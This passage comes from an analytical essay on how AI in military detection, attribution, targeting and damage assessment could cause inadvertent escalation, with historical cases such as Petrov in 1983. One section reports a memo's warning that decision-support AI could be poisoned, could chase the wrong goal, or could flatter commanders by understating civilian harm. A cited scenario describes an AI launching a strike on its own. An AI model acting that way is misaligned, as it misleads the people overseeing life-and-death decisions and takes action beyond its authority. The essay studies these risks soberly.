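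Erskine and Miller examine an earlier decision, whether to go to war at all. They argue that keeping a human "in the loop" resolves fewer problems than governments suggest, because a leader may end up endorsing an output that nobody in the room can audit. A president might also receive several conflicting AI assessments in the middle of a crisis, because the United States has 18 intelligence organizations, many of them rivals, and each could build its own AI systems.

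Erskine and Miller see disagreement between agencies' systems as an added problem, but it could also help. The president would at least learn that one of the systems is wrong, which a single merged recommendation would hide. Disagreement is useful only if the agencies have different evidence or methods, though, and agencies that license the same commercial model might agree simply because they share it.

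They acknowledge that their forecast, in which AI increasingly shapes decisions to go to war, is still speculative. Governments make these decisions in secret, so outsiders may not know whether it has come true.

### Fear of the other side's warning system

Thomas Schelling described a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think the other is about to, and each knows the other may think the same.

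Fast warning systems can put governments in this position. Suppose a rival country has a detector identical to the invented one and will attack whenever it gives a single alarm. The rival's detector gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 quiet periods, which adds about 10 mistaken attacks per 10,000 periods to the 1 attack that would have happened anyway. The first country then faces an attack in about 11 of 10,000 periods, and an alarm on its own detector means a 52 percent chance of attack, up from 9 percent.

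The first country's detector hasn't changed, but its alarms are now more likely to be real because its rival is quicker to strike. If the first country starts acting on single alarms too, the rival's alarms also become more likely to be real, and the rival has to redo its own calculation. People make every decision in this loop, and no autonomous weapon is involved.

If the rival waits for a second, independent alarm, it mistakenly attacks only about once per million periods, and the 9 percent figure barely changes. Each country therefore benefits when its enemy's warning system is accurate and its enemy's leaders take the time to check it.

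No government is known to follow a rule as crude as attacking on one alarm, but governments act on their beliefs about rivals, which can be wrong. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, writes that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often citing outdated or inaccurate projections of budgets and development. He compares this to Soviet Cold War worries about a missile gap with the United States.

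Johnson, a political scientist, builds on work by Barry Posen, who identified three causes of inadvertent escalation. One is the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. A rival could see a new, purely defensive sensor network as preparation for a first strike. Another cause is the fog of war, the confusion of any conflict. Johnson argues that AI could worsen it, because leaders who receive too much information, some of it false, will depend more on mental shortcuts. The confusion can also increase their fear of a surprise attack.

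Posen's remaining cause is offensive military doctrine. If a country plans early strikes on command centers and air defenses, its opponent may mistake a limited conventional operation for the start of a counterforce attack. With better detection, the opponent would see more of the preparations sooner, but still would not see where the strikes were meant to stop.

Fear of a fast defeat could also lead a country to change its rules for using nuclear weapons, possibly years before any crisis. Horowitz describes how leaders who expect to lose a conventional war very quickly might adopt launch on warning, or give commanders authority to use nuclear weapons without further approval. A human would still authorize the strike, but under a policy that leaves very little time to question the warning.

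Johnson (2025) illustrates the problem with a fictional scenario, one of two in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. In 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an autonomous Chinese vessel. Command systems on both sides classify the collision and the events after it as hostile, recommend stronger countermeasures, and overwhelm their operators with advice. A limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours.

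The scenario is useful for thinking through a sequence of events, but it is weak evidence for this mechanism. Taiwan's systems deploy missile batteries automatically, so the scenario mixes bad advice with automated action. In the other scenario, an American ship's AI launches a preemptive strike by itself, which fits the flash-war argument instead. Neither scenario shows what would happen if software only advised and people made each decision.

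### Blaming someone before checking

A mistaken attribution can escalate a crisis even if the detection was correct. In the earlier example of a missile hitting a port in peacetime, software matches the debris and flight path to the neighboring state's army within an hour, with 80 percent confidence. The prime minister blames the neighbor on television. Three days later, investigators find that a militia had stolen the missile.

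At 80 percent confidence, one such announcement in five would be wrong even if the software's confidence was accurate. That error rate may be acceptable in a private briefing, where the prime minister can ask for more evidence. A public accusation is much riskier because retracting it can look weak or incompetent, and opponents at home may demand retaliation before the correction.

Johnson connects this kind of pressure to Schelling's idea of tying one's own hands. Threatening publicly makes it harder for a leader to back down, which can make the threat more credible but also remove a way out. His main example is the insults and threats that Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un exchanged in 2017. He also describes how, after a 2019 terrorist attack in Jammu and Kashmir, false images and stories spread in India during a heated election and increased calls for retaliation against Pakistan.

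These cases show that public rhetoric can narrow a leader's choices, but not that faster attribution caused the problem. Governments can also sometimes resist public pressure. For example, after an international tribunal ruled against China over the South China Sea in 2016, Chinese censors suppressed nationalist posts that called for war with the Philippines.

The little research on AI-assisted attribution is mostly about cyberattacks, and almost no public work seems to test whether AI can attribute drone or missile strikes. This gap is serious because drones can also be hard to trace. *Attribution and Operational Art* (2018) lists covert drone strikes alongside hard-to-trace cyberattacks as ways to hurt an opponent without making it obvious who is responsible.

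One of the few direct tests of automated attribution used WhisperGate, a cyberattack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) started from the existing conclusion that Unit 29155 of Russian military intelligence was responsible. Adamov and Carlsson gave technical traces and descriptions of the attackers' methods to conventional machine-learning classifiers and to ChatGPT. Some of the evidence overlapped with that of Unit 74455, which belongs to the same service, but the results also pointed strongly to Unit 29155, especially when ChatGPT was fine-tuned or given additional intelligence.

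Adamov and Carlsson studied one attack whose author they already knew, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that AI with proper fine-tuning can solve the attribution problem. The confusion they found was also fairly unlikely to cause escalation, since Moscow would be responsible either way. A harder test would use new attacks, including some in which one state had imitated another.

AI could also help attackers who imitate other groups. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers whether AI might speed up attribution or make it harder because attackers share tools and plant false clues. If analysts identify a group by its habits, and software can easily copy those habits, faster matching could lead a government to blame the wrong country sooner.

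Even perfect technical matching would only partly establish who was responsible for an attack. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes between finding the machine an attack came from, the person who operated it, and the adversary ultimately responsible. A program that traces an attack to a server has found only the machine, much as combat identification finds only a launcher. Identifying the operator and the adversary requires sources such as human informants, intercepted messages and knowledge of the political situation. Rid and Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, also reject the idea that attribution is only a technical problem, and argue that it is "what states make of it".

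This suggests separating the private finding from the public accusation as a precaution. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* treats going public as a separate decision that requires officials to consider allies and the wider political situation as well as the evidence. But allied support can be misleading, because allies who endorse an accusation after reading the same intelligence add diplomatic weight without providing independent confirmation.

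Slow attribution also has drawbacks, because rumors can spread while people wait for an answer. Fast attribution can clear a suspect, as it did after a missile landed in Poland in November 2022. *Time*, a book chapter on attribution, argues that focusing on speed can mislead, because timing matters more for national security than the number of hours. An answer that arrives before leaders commit themselves is useful even if it took a week.

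### Earlier warning can buy time

The best reply to these concerns is that faster detection, unlike faster decision-making, gives leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and software reports it three minutes sooner, leaders have three more minutes to decide. Horowitz argues that faster recognition of a launch "could buy back time" that faster missiles have taken away. With less pressure, leaders could think more carefully and might be less likely to strike over a false warning.

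The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, estimates that a US president may have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate after a launch is detected. It lists extra decision time as one benefit of AI tools, provided that militaries apply them correctly.

Better sensors could also prevent false alarms. In the invented example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent removes nine out of ten false alarms and raises the chance that an alarm is real from 9 to about 50 percent. Raising the share of attacks that the detector catches from 99 to 99.9 percent leaves that chance at about 9 percent. Better AI could therefore help a lot with this problem if it rejects more sunlight and clouds, but would do little if it mainly catches more attacks.

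Sankaran proposes software that would look for reasons to think an alert was false, rather than confirm an attack faster. Its designers would train it on past false alerts and warning-system failures. It would give some support to an officer with a hunch that the system was wrong, which was roughly the position of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983.

The idea is appealing because it uses AI as a second check, but past false alarms are few and varied, and the next one might have a new cause. An enemy might also try to make a real attack look like a past false alarm. Even an imperfect check could still help if its errors differed from the main system's.

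Horowitz sees another reason for optimism: militaries want their systems to work. They test equipment and usually dislike giving up control, especially over nuclear weapons. Many pessimistic scenarios assume that they will install unreliable software where it would be most dangerous. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use.

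Too little trust can be dangerous as well. Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. During the period of distrust, leaders might ignore a good system when it correctly reports that an alarm was false. He admits that there isn't yet enough evidence to test this pattern for AI in nuclear systems, or to settle the wider debate.

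### Where the extra minutes go

Early detection gives leaders more time. Whether anyone uses it to check what was detected depends on when leaders must decide and when better evidence can reach them.

Suppose, again with invented times, that a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the target country needs 5 minutes to carry out a retaliation order, so its leaders must decide by minute 25. Radar can confirm or contradict the first warning at minute 12. If that warning reaches the leaders at minute 2 instead of minute 5, they gain three minutes, and they still have 13 minutes to decide after the radar report. Faster detection helps them as long as nobody persuades them to decide before that report.

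Now suppose the missile needs only 8 minutes, the shortest flight time Sankaran gives, so the leaders must decide by minute 3. Under the old system, the warning came too late for them to launch before impact, so they had to wait. The new system gives them a minute to launch on a warning from a single sensor. Faster detection has therefore made it possible for them to launch by mistake when they previously could not.

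*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which presents a mathematical model for intelligence analysts, describes the timing of a warning as a balance between false alerts and missed attacks, given how much lead time the response plans need. A country that can respond more quickly can wait longer for evidence. Automation that speeds up the response could therefore also make a crisis safer, if leaders use the saved minutes to delay their decision.

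Leaders are more likely to wait if their country can survive doing so. Suppose that launching causes the country 60 units of damage, because it starts or continues a war whether or not the alarm is real. Waiting leads to 100 units of damage if the attack is real and none if it is false. Launching then looks better once the chance of a real attack passes 60 percent. If the country's forces are so well protected that launching early reduces the damage only from 100 to 95, the chance has to pass 95 percent. In the table, two alarms with a 1 percent shared flaw indicate a 90 percent chance of a real attack, which is enough to favor launching in the first situation but not in the second.

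Leaders do not decide by such simple arithmetic, but it helps explain why Horowitz emphasizes a country's confidence in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. He expects countries with high confidence to take fewer risks with AI. Countries that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting, and they also have the most to lose by waiting for a second sensor.

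## Faster tracking, target nomination and damage assessment under human authorization

Automation can create escalation risk even when a person authorizes every attack. A country can wait out a doubtful alarm if it is confident that its rival cannot find all its missiles. Better tracking could remove that confidence before anyone proposes a strike. Later in the kill chain, software can nominate more targets than people can examine, rank them without regard to how the enemy will react, and report damage so fast that people order a second strike before reconsidering the first.

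### Missiles that cannot hide

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces, or the ability to do so. It does not require nuclear weapons, because a conventional missile can destroy a truck-mounted launcher if the attacker knows where it is. Mobile launchers and submarines survive mainly because nobody can track them all at once. Better tracking can therefore give a country a counterforce ability even if it built its sensors for another purpose.

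In a SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer expect AI to strengthen counterforce through better surveillance, targeting and missile guidance. In a crisis, a country whose missiles are being tracked might launch first because it fears losing them. The country tracking them might also become more willing to attack them with conventional weapons.

Whether any of a country's launchers survive a surprise attack depends heavily on how many it has. If its rival can destroy any launcher it can locate, the chance of losing all of them is the chance of locating one, raised to the power of the number of launchers. The table gives this chance using invented figures, and assumes that each launcher hides independently of the others.

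| Chance of locating each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the rival's chance of destroying each launcher rises from 50 to 90 percent, the country with 100 launchers can still expect to keep about ten. The country with 10 launchers can expect to keep one, and has about a one-in-three chance of keeping none. That one-in-three figure assumes each launcher survives or is lost independently, but thick cloud could conceal many at once, and a stolen patrol schedule could expose them all.

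Chernavskikh and Palayer reach a similar conclusion without calculations. They expect that, in the near term, the most advanced nuclear powers will keep enough submarines, silos and airbases to retaliate. Countries with smaller and less varied forces, such as India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

A government that fears its launchers can be tracked has to guess how well its rival can track them, because the rival will not reveal this. If it guesses that the tracking is good, it may send the launchers out of their bases early in a crisis. Moving them makes them harder to hit, but the rival's software will detect the movement, and launchers leaving base for safety look much like launchers preparing to fire. The rival then has a reason to strike before it loses sight of them.

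Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, calls this kind of constant exposure "ambient lethality". She argues that persistent tracking at sea can coerce an opponent even if nobody fires, because its ships have less room to maneuver. She also sees a paradox in faster systems, which may help forces survive a battle while increasing the pressure on their leaders to strike first. Her account is conceptual, and she doesn't measure either effect.

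The evidence from Russia is mixed. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, according to the SIPRI paper, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use. Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons. But it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so the strikes did not threaten its ability to retaliate, and its response is weak evidence of what a country with ten launchers would do.

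### One radar, two jobs

A military can attack nuclear forces by mistake when they share bases, sensors, missiles or command systems with conventional forces, which is known as entanglement. The United States uses the same satellites to detect nuclear and conventional missile attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. Tracking software could correctly identify an Iskander and follow it for days without anyone learning which kind it carries.

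Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, examines how conventional strikes on shared warning and command systems could lead to nuclear war between the United States and either China or Russia. Suppose one country destroys a radar because it guides the enemy's air defenses, but the radar also watches for nuclear missiles. Acton identifies three ways in which the strike could create pressure to escalate:

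- **Crisis instability.** The country that lost the radar fears that it will soon be unable to retaliate, so it considers using its nuclear weapons while it can.
- **Misinterpreted warning.** It concludes that the attacker is blinding it in preparation for a nuclear strike.
- **The damage-limitation window.** It believes it can still reduce the damage from a nuclear war, for example by destroying some enemy missiles first, but expects to lose that option as it loses more sensors.

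Escalation in these cases is inadvertent, since the attacker meant to win a conventional battle. Acton's argument is about vulnerable command systems and does not depend on AI. Automation could increase the risk by helping militaries find and hit more of these systems, or by putting them on a target list without a warning that they also serve nuclear forces.

### What a ranked list leaves out

A nomination system might rank targets by multiplying military value by the chance of a successful strike. In a hypothetical example, a fuel depot with a value of 60 and a 90 percent chance of being destroyed scores 54. A radar with a value of 90 and an 80 percent chance of being destroyed scores 72, so it ranks first.

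The radar also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. Suppose hitting it has a 2 percent chance of causing a nuclear crisis, which leaders would count as a loss of 2,000. The expected loss is 40, which lowers the radar's score to 32 and puts the depot first. Neither number can be read from satellite images, because the 2 percent depends on the enemy's thresholds and the 2,000 is a political judgment.

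An officer who sees only the original list can reject the radar, but first has to think of a reason that isn't on the list. The better choice may also be to wait, which a list of targets doesn't include as an option.

*AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, 2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes this as a system that shapes the decision "before the human enters it". In the memo's example, software gives analysts a ranked list of targets with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each, but no estimate of how the enemy would react. Elsewhere, though, the memo warns that a system optimized for tactical results may recommend escalatory actions because it gives too little weight to political consequences.

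Psychological research suggests why an initial target list may influence the final decision. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) points to anchoring, the tendency of later judgments to stay close to an initial reference point. It also cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people build a story from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. Reviewers can see the targets on a list but need effort to imagine alternatives. Both effects come from general research on judgment, so they make the list's influence plausible but don't show how strong it is on trained targeting staff.

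### More approvals, more chances to cross a line

Faster target nomination could widen a war even if every target is correctly identified, because more strikes create more chances to cross a threshold the attacker doesn't know about. Suppose each approved strike has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing one. The chance of at least one crossing is about 1 percent on a day with 10 strikes and about 26 percent on a day with 300, even if officers review each target just as carefully.

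This example overstates the effect of numbers because it treats all strikes alike. The enemy probably learns nothing new from the three-hundredth attack on an ammunition truck, but might from the first attack on a power station, a leader's home or a base in another province. A large supply of nominations is therefore most dangerous when it leads a campaign to strike new kinds of target.

Commanders' demands for a set number of targets can lead staff to stretch the criteria for choosing them. During the 1999 Kosovo war, General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, demanded 2,000 targets. According to Baker's essay *Kill Chain* (2026), which draws on a book by Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who served in that war, this made it easy to justify almost any target by linking it to the Serbian government. This happened without AI, and software that could fill such a quota in an afternoon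 would end the shortage of candidates without removing the temptation to stretch the criteria.

Supplies still limit how many nominations become strikes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that faster targeting will make artillery units run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply also speeds up. It proposes decision-support software for resupply and for planning air missions. Both proposals make military sense, but they would also shorten delays that currently give governments time to reconsider, much as the need for allied approval did over Kosovo.

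### Where 72 seconds comes from

Baker calculates that staff making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour would make one every 3.6 seconds, which gives each person 72 seconds per decision if 20 people share the work equally. The calculation illustrates what human authorization might mean at high speed, but it combines a result from military exercises with a goal for the future.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, software that grew out of Project Maven, and practiced with it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that roughly 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her study appears to be the earliest public source for both numbers. She left out operational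 details because the system was in use, so outsiders can't tell exactly what "performance" covered.

Army leaders hoped to reach the figure of 1,000 decisions. Probasco describes it as a vision for firing units, and the decisions include "choosing and dismissing targets". She does not say that 20 people would make all of them. The 72-second figure is therefore a thought experiment about a possible future workload, and nobody has measured it.

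Later accounts sometimes lost this distinction. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* still called the number an "ultimate goal", but Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* suggests that it has been reached. It bases this on a statement by the head of US Central Command that work that once took hours or days now takes seconds, which doesn't include an hourly rate. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon counted 13,000 targets in 38 days of its 2026 air campaign against Iran, or about 14 an hour. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Pentagon's count leaves out the candidates that staff dismissed.

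Even at 1,000 an hour, review times could vary widely around the 72-second average. If a reviewer dismisses 45 obvious mistakes in 20 seconds each, 45 minutes of the hour remain for the other five, or nine minutes each. This works only if the reviewer can tell quickly which five are hard. A target that looks routine on the screen, such as the radar with two jobs, might be among the 45.

A military can also choose how many reviewers to use. If each decision took ten minutes, making 1,000 an hour would require about 167 people working at once. That is far fewer than 2,000, so a military could keep most of the staff savings and still give reviewers time to think.

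### Deadlines that commanders set

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish "inherent" time shortages, which come from the situation itself, from "induced" ones, which people impose. A ship's crew under missile attack faces an inherent shortage because it has to decide before the missile arrives. An analyst told to clear 50 nominations in an hour faces an induced one. The paper's own example of an inherent shortage is nuclear early warning. For induced shortages, it uses press reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza, in which intelligence staff described pressure from superiors to keep up with the software.

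A government cannot slow an incoming missile, so it has to invest in better sensors, protected forces and procedures that work in minutes. When its own targeting process causes the shortage of time, it can end the shortage by ordering staff to nominate fewer targets, add reviewers, or stop using targets per day as a measure of performance.

Many cases fall between the two. If the launcher in the forest is about to drive away, the staff face a real deadline, but if they miss it they lose the target without being in danger themselves. If the launcher is about to fire at a city, the deadline is much closer to the inherent kind. Commanders who treat every fleeting target as an emergency will leave themselves very little time for any decision.

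When one side chooses to strike faster, it can also force the other side to decide faster. If a country strikes hundreds of targets a day, its opponent has good reason to think that its own missiles and headquarters won't last the week. The opponent's leaders may respond by firing early or delegating authority to local commanders.

Amoroso and colleagues also question whether AI can relieve the inherent kind of shortage. Software might report a launch three minutes sooner, but officers would have to verify the report because a false one would be so dangerous. If the software is opaque and verification takes four extra minutes, leaders end up with one minute less than before. This weakens but doesn't defeat the argument that earlier detection gives leaders more time. Checks that the old system would also require add no extra delay, and better software might need fewer of them.

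Another approach, proposed in a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense institute, is for people to exercise judgment in advance, with full information and no time pressure, instead of in the seconds available during a live engagement. This would help with questions that stay the same, such as whether a dam is ever an acceptable target. It is less suited to escalation, because the thresholds for it can move during a war. A strike that leaders approved on Monday may look very different on Thursday if peace talks began on Wednesday, so advance approval needs an expiry date and a reliable way to cancel it.

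### A second strike before anyone reconsiders

The Maven workflow that Probasco describes runs from intelligence analysts to commanders to firing units, then back to analysts who assess the damage. If software speeds up the damage assessment, a repeat strike can follow the first within minutes.

Suppose a force attacks 100 targets and destroys 80. Its assessment software correctly reports the other 20 as intact but also reports 8 of the destroyed targets as intact. It recommends 28 repeat strikes, 8 of them on wreckage. An officer may approve all 28 quickly because leaders already approved the same targets that morning.

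The enemy cannot know that these are repeat strikes. If the first attack was meant as a limited warning, the pause after it was part of the message, because it gave the enemy government time to respond. A second wave 20 minutes later could look like the opening of a longer campaign. Even the 20 strikes that were militarily justified would then be inadvertent escalation.

The opposite error, reporting damage that did not happen, can keep a failing campaign going. In the late 1960s, the US military scattered about 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a jungle supply route from North Vietnam, and computers used their signals to direct aircraft to convoys. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. According to Baker, the CIA reported that one year's claims exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. The sensors couldn't reliably distinguish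 trucks from ox carts, and the North Vietnamese set them off with recordings of engines.

Baker's explanation is that the system's own output was the only measure of its success. The same could happen if one program both identifies targets and assesses damage. A program that mistook a logging truck for a missile launcher might report after the strike that a launcher had been destroyed. Commanders would believe the enemy was weaker than it was, and might continue an attack they would otherwise have stopped.

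Fast damage assessment can also prevent further strikes, because a commander who learns within minutes that a single strike has worked can cancel the next one. Whether it mainly helps to stop or continue the strikes depends largely on the orders. Early information helps leaders stop if staff must get fresh political approval for a repeat strike, but it mainly helps the force continue if the original approval covers repeats until the target is gone.

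### Control across the whole process

Before the current systems appeared, some targeting specialists had already objected to the common view that people exercise control over autonomous weapons at the moment of firing. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argued that militaries could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and people still made the critical decisions about when and how to use them.

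In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argued that any analysis of "meaningful human control", the phrase that dominated the UN debate, should start with targeting practice. In a shorter version for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Autonomous weapons* (2018), she argued that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context. A pilot who releases a guided bomb on coordinates from headquarters may know less about the target than the analysts who chose it two days earlier. On this view, the analysts and planners exercised much of the control over that strike.

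In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018), a researcher at CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, applied similar reasoning to risk and argued that the public debate focused on the wrong dangers. He compared it to the oil company BP, which required employees to put lids on their coffee cups three years before its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. He argued that common fears about autonomous weapons ignored the larger process in which militaries use weapons, and that the actual risk from the dangers people feared was low. He was more concerned about issues like testing, training and AI that makes targeting decisions harder to understand.

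Lewis measured risk by outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire, so his conclusion cannot settle whether autonomous weapons would cause escalation. A process with many human checks might catch a misidentified bus and still approve a strike on a dual-purpose radar, because reviewers check whether a target is lawful and correctly identified, not whether striking it would cause escalation.

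The argument's implications have also changed since 2018. If human control comes from the whole process, a safe weapon at the end of it is less reassuring once software does much of the finding, ranking and assessing. The final approval may look the same even if the people who used to question the target earlier in the process are gone.

### A directive that stops at the weapon

Rosen and Anderson-Samways address this concern by proposing a policy to close the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves around decision-support systems. They write that officials have given these systems little attention because of a flawed assumption that software preserves human judgment if a person makes the final decision.

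The memo describes several ways the software could fail without anyone noticing a malfunction. An enemy could corrupt its training data or feed it false sensor readings. Training could reward the wrong goal, so that the software favors targets that are easy to confirm over targets that matter. Its output might also be skewed toward what commanders want to hear, for example by underestimating civilian harm. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with advanced AI models, but the memo does not document them in military operations.

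Its authors recommend four remedies:

1. Extend the directive to decision support. Each engagement would have a named person accountable for it, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. Systems would keep readable records of their reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare".
2. Fund research on reliability and security, including tests in simulated military settings under time pressure and with a risk of escalation.
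3. Set purchasing standards, so that contractors have to show that their systems follow commanders' intent and resist manipulation.
4. Train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognize the ways these systems fail.

Requiring human review at each stage would conflict with a very high tempo. A reviewer who has 72 seconds per target and must check the work of four stages can spend an average of 18 seconds on each. If the rule were seriously enforced, a military would have to add reviewers or nominate fewer targets, which may be the rule's most useful effect.

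Providing these records would be harder than it sounds. Baker writes that Maven uses computer vision and sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, for detection, and that language models were added years later to summarize documents and answer questions. A language model can write out its reasoning, but an image classifier normally produces a label and a score, so investigators would also need the original images, the software version and the rejected alternatives.

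Most of the memo's proposals would make individual strikes more accurate and easier to investigate. They do less to prevent strikes on a long list of correctly identified, lawful targets from together widening a war. The tests in escalation-prone settings come closest to addressing that problem. A more direct rule might require separate approval for any new category of target, or for any system that might support nuclear forces.

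### Officers can refuse

The strongest evidence that people can resist pressure to act quickly comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers led some shifts in the American-run air operations center, under tighter rules of engagement than their colleagues. Baker recounts a study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, who found that the British officers reconsidered risks more methodically and often kept operations from moving too fast. Fyfe recorded no friendly fire and no significant collateral damage on British-led shifts.

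The comparison shows that a few people with authority can slow a fast campaign from inside, though it was not a controlled experiment and concerns accidents and civilian harm rather than escalation. Soldiers have also refused to use the software. Probasco reports that operators in the Scarlet Dragon program disabled algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* takes the more optimistic view that Maven can speed up targeting without losing analytical rigor. That is plausible where the software replaces clerical work. Before Maven, operators copied data such as coordinates by hand between eight or nine systems, which required little judgment.

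Refusing a recommendation is harder when the operator has an incentive to accept it. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrides the software takes the blame if the override goes wrong, but can blame the software after accepting a bad recommendation. The British officers had rank, different rules and another government behind them, all of which a junior analyst with a quota lacks. Refusing one bad target also does not change the pace of the whole campaign, which only a senior commander or a political leader can do.

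### Cheap predictions and scarce judgment

A deeper objection is that AI may not speed up war very much. The economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in 2022 that AI makes people more important in war. Lindsay (2023) explains why in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, using an analogy from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter and jam. Similarly, when AI makes prediction easier, demand rises for good data and for human judgment about what to predict and what to do with the answer. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as the identity of a vehicle in a photograph.

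Lindsay argues that data is unreliable in war because enemies hide and deceive, and that judgment is difficult because allies, agencies and politicians disagree about aims. He also notes that machine learning works best when the thing it has learned changes slowly, so AI would undermine its own performance if it made war change faster. He expects more complicated organizations and limited conflicts that drag on, rather than a series of quick machine-led victories.

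His doubts about the technology have held up less well than his point about judgment. He joked in 2023 that war at machine speed would always be ten years away, but the Pentagon has since used Maven to help strike thousands of targets in weeks. Software can learn to find vehicles and buildings far more easily than it can learn to predict when a government will go to war, because vehicles and buildings appear in huge numbers of images.

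That difference creates the problem at authorization. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets an hour and 20 reviewers spend ten minutes on each. They decide 120 an hour, and the other 880 join the queue. Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that human judgment has become the scarce resource. A commander can accept the queue, and the war then goes no faster than the reviewers. The commander can also cut each review to one minute, which speeds up the war by reducing the human judgment it most needs.

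### Could better targeting keep a war small?

More accurate information might also limit a war. A military that knows which building houses a headquarters can attack it without bombing the whole district. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI tools could reduce civilian harm or increase it, depending on how well leaders implement and oversee them. The same is probably true of escalation. A tired planner might forget to check a target against a list of radars, bases and satellites that may serve nuclear forces. Software could check every nomination and hold any match for senior review.

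Such a list would be one of the easiest precautions to adopt, because the software could quickly find the few decisions that deserve more time. Its main weakness is incomplete data. Governments keep their nuclear command systems secret, so an attacker's list would have gaps, and its planners might take the absence of a warning as proof that a target was safe to strike. An opponent could fill the gaps by saying which radars to leave alone, but that would also tell the attacker which ones to destroy first in a counterforce strike.

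## Past incidents sorted by the stage that went wrong

Militaries have made dangerous mistakes at every stage of the kill chain, usually with machines much simpler than today's AI. The seven cases here date from 1962 to 2022. Six match the stages of a strike, and the other concerns attribution. Investigators, historians or journalists have studied each case closely, though they still dispute some important details.

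### Find: five missiles that were probably sunlight

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow. Soviet satellites had reported an American missile launch, and they soon reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, had to judge whether the warning was real.

The new satellites were supposed to give Soviet leaders about 30 minutes to decide what to do, up from about 15 with ground radars. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight caused the alarm. The sun, the satellite and an American missile base in Montana had lined up, and high clouds above the base probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite. More "launches" appeared as other clouds caught the light. If so, the five reports shared one cause and did not confirm each other.

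Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm because he reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. His main argument was about American strategy and could have misled him if the United States had chosen to begin with a small attack.

Petrov was probably one of several safeguards against a Soviet launch, though popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov prevented one. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Alerts went up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov could neither order nor veto a launch. Podvig says Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary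 command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order, and would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Chatham House gives Petrov more credit, because his report may have prevented that preliminary command.

The next year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different angle, so the same reflection could not trigger a false detection on both satellites at once.

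### Fix: an airliner that seemed to dive

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used and flew toward the ship. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the plane correctly. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the system's recordings show the plane climbing steadily to about 13,000 feet. But in the last minute a crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending. Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was already sure an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously made the evidence fit.

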